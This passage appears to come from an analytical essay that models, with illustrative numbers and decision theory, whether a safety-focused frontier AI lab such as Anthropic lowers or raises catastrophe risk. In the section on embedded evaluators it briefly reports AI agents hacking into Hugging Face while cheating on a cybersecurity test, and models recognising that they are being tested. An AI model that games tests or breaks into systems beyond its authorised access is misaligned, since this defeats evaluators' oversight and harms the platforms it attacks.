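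If each month of earlier arrival adds a risk *v*, the lab's acceleration adds *mv* when *d* is 0. *R*, the risk from the same work in rivals' hands, includes the same amount, because rivals who did all of it on the same dates would bring the capability forward just as far. The net-risk formula, *N* = *L* − *dR* − *S*, therefore already counts (1 − *d*)*m* months of acceleration against the lab. In the illustrative base case (*L* = 8, *R* = 10, *S* = 2), suppose that each month adds 1 unit of risk and *m* is 4. Acceleration then accounts for 4 of the 8 units in *L* and 4 of the 10 in *R*. At *d* = 0.75, the lab brings the capability forward by one month, which adds 1 unit. Its models are 0.5 units less dangerous than those they displace and its safety work removes 2 units, so in total it lowers risk by 1.5 units.

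### Full replacement with a lag

The formula assumes that rivals would have kept to the lab's schedule. If they would have done all of the work, but each piece of it *ℓ* months later, then *d* is 1 and the lab still brings the capability forward by *ℓ* months. This delay is the replacement lag. When rivals would have done only part of the work, the lab brings the capability forward by roughly

(1 − *d*)*m* + *dℓ* months

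With *m* = 4, *d* = 0.75 and a lag of two months, the one month becomes two and a half.

A late replacement would have been less dangerous than a prompt one, so displacing it removes less risk. The break-even fraction becomes

*d\** = (*L* − *S*) / (*R* − *ℓv*)

If each month of acceleration still counts as 1 unit of harm, a two-month lag raises the base case's break-even fraction from 0.6 to 0.75. A four-month lag raises it to 1, so the lab breaks even only if rivals would have done everything it did. A defender who says someone else would have built the same model "within a year" may be right about *d* and still concede several months of acceleration.

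### How far apart the leaders are

Benchmark scores give some indication of how quickly AI developers catch up with each other. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index and records which model ranks first. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

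The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch counts models, and some of them overtook others from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5 led for 61 days until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

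Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on top for 84 days in the summer of 2024 before OpenAI's o1-mini beat it. On a simple reading, Anthropic brought that level of capability forward by at most 12 weeks.

Other gaps are longer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap is 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

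### Why the lag might differ without the lab

These figures all come from a world in which the leaders exist, so none of them is the replacement lag. Followers learn from leaders. A working model proves that something is possible, and rivals can find clues in its behaviour about how its makers trained it, so they waste less time on approaches that fail. They can also train their own models on its answers. Competition matters too, because a company that has just lost first place has a reason to hurry. Both effects make the observed lag shorter than the lag in a world without the lab.

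A bias also runs in the other direction. A company may withhold a finished model until a competitor's release pushes it to publish. In that case, rivals might have had the capability at about the same date without the lab, though the public might have waited much longer for it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* sets its deadlines using a judgment by forecasters at the AI Futures Project about how much difference a leader makes. They put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but think the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, the lag without an active leader is one and a half to three times the observed lag. The estimate is about countries, and a rival with fewer chips would take longer to make the same progress whether or not it had been copying anyone. Still, the estimate suggests that a defender should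 hesitate before using seven weeks as an upper limit.

Adding up a lab's leads can overstate how much it accelerated AI. A lab that has been seven weeks ahead on five occasions has brought today's AI forward by 35 weeks only if the whole field built on each lead and every later step came sooner as a result. If rivals were following their own schedules and would have reached the latest level in the same month anyway, the five leads caused no lasting acceleration.

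### What seven weeks could cost

Gan calculated, for two levels of danger, how much cumulative hazard the industry avoids by extending the takeoff by one month. The table applies his values to a lab that makes the whole industry arrive seven weeks (1.6 months) earlier. The last three rows come from arithmetic on his figures.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Total cumulative hazard | 1.39 | 0.29 |
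| Hazard avoided per month of delay | 0.083 (8.3%) | 0.017 (1.7%) |
| Hazard added by arriving seven weeks earlier | 0.13 | 0.027 |
| Risk of catastrophe without the seven weeks | 71.4% | 22.9% |
| Increase in risk from the seven weeks | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |

The two values of a month, 8.3% and 1.7%, differ fivefold because the total hazards do. A month of delay removes about 6% of the cumulative hazard in either case, but that hazard is 1.39 in one and 0.29 in the other. Someone who prefers the higher value is therefore judging how dangerous AI is, rather than how useful extra time would be. The costs are closer together in percentage points because, in the more dangerous scenario, a catastrophe would usually happen with or without the seven weeks.

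Both acceleration costs are much larger than the total risk from the lab's own activities in the base case, which is 0.8 percentage points. On Gan's numbers, a lab would add that much risk if it brought the takeoff forward by about 12 days in the first scenario, or 19 in the second. If his scenario is even roughly right, most of the debate about a frontier lab should be about its effect on timing.

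His figures apply to months during the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous and changes fastest, so they are of little use for judging a month gained in 2022. They also depend on people using the time well. At the higher level of danger, an extra month lowers hazard by 10.8% because researchers learn more about safety, and raises it by 2.6% because dangerous systems are in use for longer. If safety researchers learned nothing, delay would only add exposure, and in Gan's model neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Critics who stress acceleration therefore have to believe that safety research works, as do defenders who credit the lab with much of a safety benefit.

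### Replacement on the safety side

The safety replacement fraction, *s*, is the share of the lab's safety benefit that others would have produced without it. The lab can take credit only for the remainder, so (1 − *s*)*S* replaces *S*:

*N* = *L* − *dR* − (1 − *s*)*S*

*d\** = [*L* − (1 − *s*)*S*] / *R*

In the base case, the break-even fraction is 0.6 if nobody else would have produced any of the safety benefit, 0.7 if others would have produced half of it, and 0.8 if they would have produced all of it (*s* = 1). When *s* = 1, the lab's safety work makes no difference, so the case for the lab depends entirely on its being less dangerous than its rivals.

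A natural starting point is to assume that others would have replaced the lab's frontier work and its safety work to the same extent. Setting *s* equal to *d* gives

*L* − *d\*R* − (1 − *d\**)*S* = 0

*d\** = (*L* − *S*) / (*R* − *S*)

which is 6/8, or 0.75, in the base case. The denominator is smaller than before because the rivals who would have taken the lab's place would have brought some safety benefit with them, so displacing them removes less risk.

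Suppose that both fractions are 0.7. The lab then adds 8 − 7 − 0.6 = 0.4 units of risk. A defender might apply replacement only to the models, subtracting the risk from those that rivals would have trained but crediting the lab with every safety paper. This gives 8 − 7 − 2 = −1, which wrongly implies that the lab lowers risk. A critic might make the opposite mistake, discounting the safety papers that others would have written but blaming the lab for every model it trained, which gives 8 − 0.6 = 7.4.

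The fractions can still differ. Companies earn money from frontier models, so they will usually replace a missing one if they can, while much safety research earns nothing. This suggests *s* is lower than *d*, which favours the lab. On the other hand, safety research depends heavily on a few people. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they left OpenAI, and they would presumably have kept working on it there had they stayed, perhaps with fewer resources and less say.

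Safety work can also have a replacement lag. If others would have made the same discovery two years later, the lab still provided two years of protection. Arithmetic on the figures in Gan's model gives a rough exchange rate between safety gained early and capabilities gained early. In the 75% scenario, cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.114 if every lab began the takeoff with one extra month of safety knowledge, while a month of acceleration adds 0.083. To offset the hazard from acceleration, a lab would have to bring safety knowledge forward by about three weeks for each month it brought capabilities forward. That sounds achievable, but only if its rivals use the knowledge as soon as it does.

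### Which benefits others would have produced

For interpretability research, *s* is probably fairly high today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an agreement for Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse the insides of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Evidently, someone other than Anthropic can do this work and a rival wants it. But this evidence has the same flaw as the data on lags, because Goodfire works in a field that Anthropic's published research helped to shape. It is harder to guess how much interpretability work anyone would have funded without that research.

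Anthropic's clearest claim to have come first on a safety benefit concerns its published safety policy. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 as the first of its kind, and notes that more than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans by the time of the Paris AI summit. But another company might have published such a policy if Anthropic hadn't. Some people in AI safety credit the idea to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and governments were pressing companies for commitments before each summit. Anthropic may have brought the practice forward by some months and given other companies a text to copy, which is a real benefit but smaller than causing all of those commitments.

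A lab that others copy can also do harm by setting a bad example. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 dropped some earlier promises, and the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If rivals weaken their policies in response, that loss must be subtracted from *S*. But a critic can't consistently count this loss while denying that rivals followed Anthropic's example when it was good.

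Policy influence is the hardest of these to assess, because many groups lobby for the same laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers publish safety frameworks and test results, and notes that California and New York already require this. It also recommends regular risk reports and independent evaluation, which go beyond those laws. These additional requirements would count towards *S* if a legislature adopted them because of Anthropic, but not if it would have passed them without the company's support.

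### The pledge to let evaluators in

In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so they could observe how it trains and uses its models. Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This looks like a clear case of a safety-motivated lab improving a rival's behaviour.

Anthropic has begun to keep its pledge. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. If the arrangement works, it makes Anthropic's models safer and so lowers *L*. It doesn't count toward *S*, because without Anthropic there would be no Anthropic models to inspect. The pledge adds to *S* only through whatever it caused other companies to do.

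OpenAI had other reasons to invite inspectors. Its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* covers the pledges alongside that incident, similar break-ins by Claude models, and a US Federal Trade Commission investigation of the industry. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent external auditors or evaluators.

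The idea itself wasn't new either. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, lists earlier arguments by others that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because a model can do damage inside the company long before then, much depends on the company's own procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. With those arguments already available and a serious incident to answer for, OpenAI might have let evaluators in regardless of what Anthropic did.

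OpenAI's later actions fit this explanation quite well. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements are therefore close to what the accord alone might have produced. OpenAI has not yet provided the deeper access that Altman promised specifically to match Anthropic.

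Anthropic may also have helped bring about the accord. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, credits Amodei's essay with starting the conversation and notes that President Trump and most of the largest US technology companies then supported the idea. If the essay did help, Anthropic was partly responsible for the outside pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic plausibly made embedded evaluators arrive sooner and in a somewhat stronger form, which would put *s* for this benefit well above zero but below 1.

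The size of the benefit is also in doubt. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

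### Benefits that need frontier models

Some of a lab's safety benefit depends on its training frontier models, so that part grows with *L*. Anthropic's 2023 essay argued this for research on the most capable systems. It is probably true of influence too, since rivals are more likely to copy a company that competes with them, and officials may listen more to such a company.

Other benefits depend much less on frontier models. Anyone can study an open-weight model that is about four months behind the frontier, so owning a frontier lab may give research on finished models only a few months' head start. Owning a lab helps more with research on training, because outsiders can't see most of what happens before a release. Even there, METR and Apollo get access to frontier systems without building any. They need some frontier lab to give them access, but it doesn't have to be one that safety-minded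 people founded.

Suppose that half of the base case's safety benefit, 1 unit, needs frontier work and the other unit does not, and that nobody else would have produced either. The lab could then give up frontier work entirely and still lower risk by 1 unit. To be worth doing, its frontier work has to lower risk further, but it can claim only the 1 unit of benefit that depends on it:

8 − 10*d* − 1 < 0

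So *d* has to be above 0.7 for the frontier models to lower risk on balance, although the lab as a whole breaks even at 0.6. If *d* is 0.65, the lab lowers risk by 0.5 units with its frontier models but would lower it by 1 unit without them. Showing that such a lab does more good than harm is therefore not enough to justify its training runs.

Sales of frontier models may, however, pay for safety research that could be done anywhere. If the lab could not fund that research from donations or grants, both units of benefit depend on its frontier work, and the threshold for that work falls back to 0.6.

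## Uncertainty about the displacement fraction

The evidence on hiring, investment and rivals' reactions will probably leave a wide range of plausible values for the displacement fraction, *d*. If the break-even fraction falls inside that range, the lab might do good or harm. An early investor in Anthropic complained in the LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* that "sign uncertainty sucks". Sometimes, though, the average value of *d* is enough to reach a verdict.

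### When the average is enough

Suppose that in the illustrative base case (*L* = 8, *R* = 10, *S* = 2), *d* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. The lab adds 4 units of risk in the first case and removes 3 in the second, so on average it adds 0.5 units, or 0.05 percentage points. Putting the average value of *d*, 0.55, into the formula gives the same answer: 8 − 5.5 − 2 = +0.5. This works because the formula is a straight line in *d*. With E standing for an average weighted by probability,

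E[*N*] = *L* − E[*d*]*R* − *S*

The width of the range does not affect this average. The lab would still add an average of 0.5 units if *d* were equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6, or if it were equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.

The average of *d* can differ noticeably from its most likely value. Suppose a defender of the lab is 70% sure that *d* is 0.7 and otherwise thinks it is 0.1. At 0.7 the lab removes 1 unit of risk, but the average of *d* is 0.52, where the lab adds 0.8 units. The defender could be right that rivals would probably have done most of the work and still be wrong to conclude that the lab lowers risk on average.

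If *L*, *R* and *S* are also uncertain, for reasons unrelated to *d*, their averages can go into the formula in the same way. Averaging the break-even fractions instead gives the wrong answer. If *R* is equally likely to be 6 or 14, the break-even fraction is either 1 or 0.43, which averages 0.71. But the average *d* only has to exceed 0.6, the break-even fraction for the average *R* of 10.

### When the inputs move together

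Now suppose that *R* is 6 when *d* is 0.2 and 14 when *d* is 0.9. The averages of *d* and *R* are still 0.55 and 10, but the lab adds 4.8 units in the first case (8 − 1.2 − 2 = 4.8) and removes 6.6 in the second (8 − 12.6 − 2 = −6.6). On average it now removes 0.9 units, which reverses the verdict.

Covariance accounts for the difference. It measures whether two quantities tend to be above or below their averages at the same time:

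Cov(*d*, *R*) = E[(*d* − E[*d*])(*R* − E[*R*])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[*dR*] − E[*d*]E[*R*], so

E[*dR*] = E[*d*]E[*R*] + Cov(*d*, *R*)

In the example, *d* is 0.35 below its average when *R* is 4 below, and 0.35 above when *R* is 4 above. The product is 1.4 both times, so the covariance is 1.4. The average risk displaced is 5.5 + 1.4 = 6.9 units, and the expected change is 8 − 6.9 − 2 = −0.9. This result is better than the averages alone would give because the lab displaces most when its rivals are most dangerous. If the pairing were reversed, with *R* at 14 when *d* is 0.2, the lab would add 1.9 units of risk on average.

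The verdict changes if the covariance between *d* and *R* exceeds 0.5. With *d* and *R* spread out as they are here, that requires a correlation of only about 0.36.

It is hard to say whether replaceable labs tend to face more dangerous rivals. In a crowded field of ambitious companies, another company is likely to do whatever work one lab leaves undone, and in Gan's main model companies also race harder when the field is more crowded. Cautious rivals would leave more of the work undone and do the rest more safely. Both patterns make the covariance positive, which strengthens the case for the lab.

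But a reckless company may pay whatever its staff and chips cost, which makes *R* high and *d* low. If rivals respond to the newcomer by racing harder, *d* may fall below 0 while their work becomes more dangerous. The sign of the covariance therefore depends mostly on what limits the reckless companies. If they are short of chips, the new lab takes chips they would have used, but if they already have all the money they can spend, losing an investor changes little. The covariance could well be positive for compute and negative for capital.

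*S* may also vary with *d*, because rivals who would have replaced most of the lab's frontier work might have replaced much of its safety work too. If *S* counts only the safety benefit that nobody else would have produced, it might be 3.5 when *d* is 0.2 and 0.5 when *d* is 0.9. The lab would then remove 1.5 units in the first case and add 2.5 in the second. The average is still +0.5, since the formula never multiplies *S* by *d*, but the two results are closer together, so finding out which value of *d* is correct is less useful.

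### What it would be worth to know

The expected value of perfect information is the average improvement that someone would get by learning the truth before deciding instead of after. Suppose the founders want only to lower the risk, and would otherwise do nothing that affects it. In the base case, with *d* equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, they should not start the lab, because it would add 0.5 units on average. If they could learn *d* first, they would start it only when *d* was 0.9. Half the time they would remove 3 units, and half the time they would change nothing:

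½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5

So knowing *d* is worth 1.5 units, or 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe probability. When *S* varies with *d* as above, the same calculation gives ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 units. When *R* varies with *d*, the founders would start the lab even without more information and remove 0.9 units on average. Knowing *d* would let them remove 6.6 units half the time, an average of 3.3, so it is worth 3.3 − 0.9 = 2.4 units. The figures in the table are all illustrative.

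| What varies with *d* | *N* if *d* = 0.2 | *N* if *d* = 0.9 | Average *N* | Value of knowing *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4 | −3 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| *R* (6 or 14) | +4.8 | −6.6 | −0.9 | 2.4 |
| *S* (3.5 or 0.5) | +2.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | +3.3 | −5.1 | −0.9 | 1.65 |

No real study would reveal *d* for certain. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whichever value is true. If it indicates 0.9, the founders should expect the lab to remove 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 units of risk, so they would go ahead. The study gives that result half the time, so it is worth 0.8 units, about half as much as knowing *d* for certain. A study that is right no more than 57% of the time is worth nothing, because the founders should expect the lab to add risk even after a favourable result, and would stay out whatever the result.

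According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on a decision. A lab could gather some almost free evidence on *d* by asking each recruit which other offers they had and each investor where the money would have gone otherwise. The answers would be biased, since people like to flatter a new employer, but they would still be better evidence about *d* than anything outsiders can see. Evidence that takes years to collect is not free, because rivals keep working in the meantime.

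### Uncertainty in the break-even fraction

Even a precise value of *d* might not settle the verdict, because the break-even fraction is uncertain too. Suppose that *R* is 10, *L* could be anywhere from 6 to 10, and *S* could be anywhere from 1 to 4. The combination most favourable to the lab gives

*d\** = (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2

and the least favourable gives

*d\** = (10 − 1) / 10 = 0.9

The lab lowers risk if *d* is above 0.9 and raises it if *d* is below 0.2, for any values of *L* and *S* within those ranges. Between these thresholds, the effect depends on *L* and *S*, so people who agree about *d* can still disagree about whether the lab lowers risk. At *d* = 0.6, for example, it could remove 4 units of risk or add 3. The averages may still favour one side, but revising the estimates of *L* and *S* could reverse that verdict.

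If *R* could also be anywhere from 6 to 14, the band would run from 0.14 to 1.5. No value of *d* between 0 and 1 would then guarantee that the lab lowers risk, but a value below 0.14 would still guarantee that it raises risk.

These bands may be too pessimistic because they assume that the worst values can all occur together. *S* may rise with *L*, since some safety benefits depend on frontier work. If *S* is 1 when *L* is 6 and 4 when *L* is 10, the difference is 5 or 6, and the break-even fraction is 0.5 or 0.6. Each input's range is as wide as before, but the band is much narrower. Someone judging Anthropic might therefore learn more by asking how much of its safety benefit depends on its frontier models than by estimating *L* and *S* separately.

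### Averaging hazards and averaging probabilities

The probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−*H*), increases with the cumulative hazard *H*, but more slowly as *H* grows. If *H* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the probability is either 39.3% or 77.7%, which averages 58.5%. Using the average hazard, *H* = 1, gives 63.2%, which overstates the risk by nearly five percentage points.

This can matter a lot for a lab that might change the course of AI development. Suppose *H* would be 1 without the lab, and the lab is equally likely to lower it to 0.5 or raise it to 1.5. The average hazard stays the same, but lowering *H* would cut the probability of catastrophe by 23.9 percentage points, while raising it would add only 14.5. On average, founding the lab lowers the probability by 4.7 points.

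The base-case lab changes *H* by only a few thousandths, and the curve is almost straight over that range. Curvature can still reverse the conclusion if the lab's effect depends on how dangerous the rest of the world is. One unit of hazard adds about 0.61 units of probability when *H* is 0.5 but only 0.22 when *H* is 1.5. Suppose the lab adds 4 units of hazard in the more dangerous world (*H* = 1.5) and removes 3 in the safer one (*H* = 0.5). It then adds about 0.9 units of probability in the first world and removes about 1.8 in the second. On average, it lowers the probability by about 0.5 units, even though it raises the average hazard.

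A crowded field of reckless companies would probably lead to the opposite pairing, with *d* and *R* both high in a world that was already dangerous. The covariance between *d* and *R* turned an expected increase of 0.5 units into a reduction of 0.9. If *H* is also 0.5 when *d* is 0.2, and 1.5 when *d* is 0.9, the lab adds 4.8 × 0.61 units of probability in the first case and removes 6.6 × 0.22 in the second, for an average increase of about 0.7. The average is an increase because the lab displaces the most dangerous work in the case where a catastrophe is likely with or without it. Using the average hazard is therefore safe only if the lab is small and its effect is unrelated to the background risk, or if the background risk is fairly certain.

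### Expected value

Under the expected-value rule, the founders should start the lab if doing so lowers the probability of catastrophe on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives two main arguments for maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first is that it works in the long run, because over many independent, similar gambles, such as a casino's bets, the average result is almost certain to be close to the expected value. This argument is weak for the founders, who will probably start only one lab.

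The second argument applies to single decisions too. If someone's preferences obey certain rules, such as preferring *A* to *C* whenever they prefer *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then they provably choose as if maximising expected utility. Anyone who rejects expected utility must therefore reject at least one of the rules. Some philosophers do, and give examples where breaking a rule seems reasonable.

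When only two outcomes matter, catastrophe or no catastrophe, even a very cautious person should, under expected utility theory, choose whichever option makes catastrophe less likely. An equal chance of adding 4 units to the chance of catastrophe or removing 3 is therefore equivalent to adding half a unit for certain. This differs from investing, where a cautious person can sensibly turn down a gamble with a good average return because losing a fortune hurts more than winning one helps.

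The rule's weakness is that it needs a probability for each value of *d*. Someone who picks 50% for lack of a better number gets a result just as exact as someone who has spent years studying the question.

### The worst case

Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. A companion article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* series describes Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they expect fewer than 30 black balls, but the second suggests that they expect more than 30.

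One rule that fits these choices is to judge each option by its lowest expected value under any probabilities that the evidence allows. For the lab, that would mean comparing the highest risk of catastrophe if the lab exists with the highest risk if it doesn't. The best argument for the rule is that nobody has to invent a probability for *d*.

Which choice has the worse worst case depends on whether the risk is better known with the lab or without it. Suppose the risk without the lab is known to be 20%, or 200 units. With the lab it would be 204 or 197, so founding has the worse worst case. Now suppose instead that the risk with the lab is known to be 200 units. Without the lab it would be 196 or 203, so not founding has the worse worst case. The lab and the beliefs about *d* are the same in both cases, and the expected-value rule gives +0.5 in both. Founders who have a good idea of where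 AI is heading without them are closer to the first case, while someone looking back at Anthropic, who can observe the world with the lab in it, is closer to the second.

A related rule, minimax regret, avoids this problem by using only the differences between the options' outcomes. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the alternative would have, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the base case, the largest regret is 4 units for founding and 3 for not founding, so under this rule the founders should stay out. If *R* varies with *d*, the largest regrets are 4.8 and 6.6, so they should go ahead.

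People who call themselves precautionary disagree about which of these rules to use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and a chemical might save it, have no effect or be unnecessary. The lake's death scores −12, and the chemical's harm to animals scores −5. Adding the chemical could result in −17, compared with −12 at worst for leaving the lake alone, so leaving it alone is better under the worst-case rule. But leaving it alone could mean a regret of 7, compared with at most 5 for adding the chemical, so adding it is better under minimax regret. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that would otherwise be lost.

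The philosopher Stephen Gardiner supports the worst-case rule, but only when the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the threats are realistic, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees. A frontier lab fits the first two conditions fairly well. But staying out guarantees no acceptable minimum, because rivals might still cause a catastrophe, and the possible gain from founding the lab is a lower chance of that catastrophe. Martin Peterson's proposal to rule out any option with a non-zero chance of a terrible outcome also fails, because it would rule out both founding the lab and staying out. Peterson has also proved impossibility results that count against precautionary principles, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to cases in which nobody can assign clear probabilities,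 where defenders had hoped the principles would hold.

A compromise is to take a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, giving the estimate more weight the more it can be trusted. If the world without the lab is held fixed and *R* varies with *d*, the best estimate is −0.9 and the worst case is +4.8. The average then favours founding only if the best estimate gets more than 84% of the weight, and few people who have tried to estimate *d* would trust their own number that much.

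### A burden of proof on the lab

Under the third rule, the founders may start the lab only if they can show, to some agreed standard, that it would lower risk. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The proposer doesn't have to prove safety with certainty, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Unlike the worst-case rule, this rule can set a standard that good evidence would meet.

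The best argument for the rule is that a company has a reason to collect evidence if it must show that its activity is safe, but a reason not to look if it may carry on until somebody proves harm. This argument applies well to the displacement fraction, because the lab can question its own recruits and investors and its critics can't. It might be fairer to share the burden, so that critics first have to give some evidence of serious harm and the lab then has to supply the information that only it has.

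Another argument comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), who show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if several well-meaning people each act on their own judgment, someone will go ahead more often than is best for everyone. Suppose a new lab would raise risk, and each of five groups has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one starts a lab is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A founder who finds that other informed, safety-minded people decided against it should therefore wonder whether their estimate was better. In reply, the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle of conformity.

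Setting the standard very high can also do harm. In the base case, founding by mistake adds 4 units of risk, and staying out by mistake forgoes a reduction of 3. If a unit of added risk counts the same as a unit of forgone reduction, the founders should go ahead once they are 57% sure that *d* is 0.9. A standard of 90% makes sense only if the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, and here it is only a third worse. Wrongly banning a chemical usually means some lost profit or convenience, but wrongly keeping a careful lab out of AI could make a catastrophe more likely. Anyone who wants a standard well above 57% needs some further reason. The most obvious ones are that founders' estimates are probably biased in their own favour and that founding a lab is hard to undo.

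### Postponing a lab and undoing one

Founders who wait can still start their lab next year, but if they start it now and later close it, rivals would keep what they had learned from it.

Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the gain from postponing an irreversible decision in order to learn more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest whose owner can preserve it or clear it for farming. Preserving the forest is worth 320 in total if it turns out to be valuable, but only 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it after a wait is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits can choose the better option after learning the forest's value, whereas one who clears it immediately can never get the 320.

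Suppose again that *R* varies with *d*, so founding now removes 0.9 units of risk on average. Suppose the founders could instead wait, learn *d*, and start a later lab with 80% of the effect, good or bad. They would start it only if *d* was 0.9, and on average they would remove ½ × 0.8 × 6.6 = 2.64 units. Waiting is better by 1.74 units, even though founding now would also lower the risk on average. It stays better if the later lab has more than about 27% of the early lab's effect. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when businesses should adopt AI, cites the same general result for investment: when a commitment is irreversible and its payoff uncertain, a positive expected value is usually not enough to justify committing now.

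The gain of 1.74 is smaller than the 2.4 units that knowing *d* was worth before. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that an option's value can't exceed the information's value, at least when the choice is all or nothing. Some of the paper's conclusions need changing when the decision-maker can choose how much to build, as a lab's founders can.

If the lab were easier to undo, founding now could be the better choice. Suppose the founders start immediately, learn *d* soon afterwards, and close the lab if *d* is 0.2. If closing undid all the harm, they would remove 3.3 units on average, more than by waiting. If a lab founded later would have 80% of the full effect, founding now is better when closing would undo more than about 72% of the harm. Expecting to undo that much seems optimistic for a frontier lab, though perhaps not for a small one that has released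 nothing.

These calculations assume that waiting reveals *d*. As the OECD stresses, delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. Founders who wait would see part of what happens without their lab, including who hires the researchers they had in mind and what the investors do with their money. They would not see how rivals would have reacted to the lab. Founders who start the lab can see how rivals react, but can only guess what would have happened without it.

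Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more warming. A lab that starts late may find that less careful companies have already set the industry's habits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares pausing development early to do safety research with pausing later. Later research may be more productive, because stronger AI systems can help with it, and it has less time to go out of date. But earlier systems go without its protection, and in the paper's model waiting is better only if later research would be more productive and early knowledge would have gone out of date.

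The founders could also start small. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about its dangers, and finds that gradual adoption is best. In this model, faster progress calls for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* also argues for small experiments, but as an alternative to pausing AI development. For a lab, starting small could mean doing safety research on other companies' models for a year or two before training any at the frontier. That would show where its staff and money came from while adding little risk.

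Starting small keeps the option open only if the founders could stop later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a sequence of decisions is an option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a limit on the possible losses, and a real decision still to make. A lab that has hired hundreds of people and promised investors a frontier model may not meet those conditions, whatever its founders intended. The founders could make stopping more credible by publishing, before they raise the money, what evidence about *d* would persuade them not to go further.

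## Published verdicts on Anthropic and the fractions they need

People who publish a verdict on Anthropic seldom put a number on the displacement fraction, *d*. But their reasons usually imply how large *d* would have to be for the verdict to hold, given some view of the lab's own risk (*L*), its rivals' risk (*R*) and its safety benefit (*S*). None of them uses these symbols, so any fraction attached to their views is an inference. Inferences that need numbers use the illustrative base case (*L* = 8, *R* = 10, *S* = 2), in which the lab breaks even at *d* = 0.6.

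### Anthropic's own case

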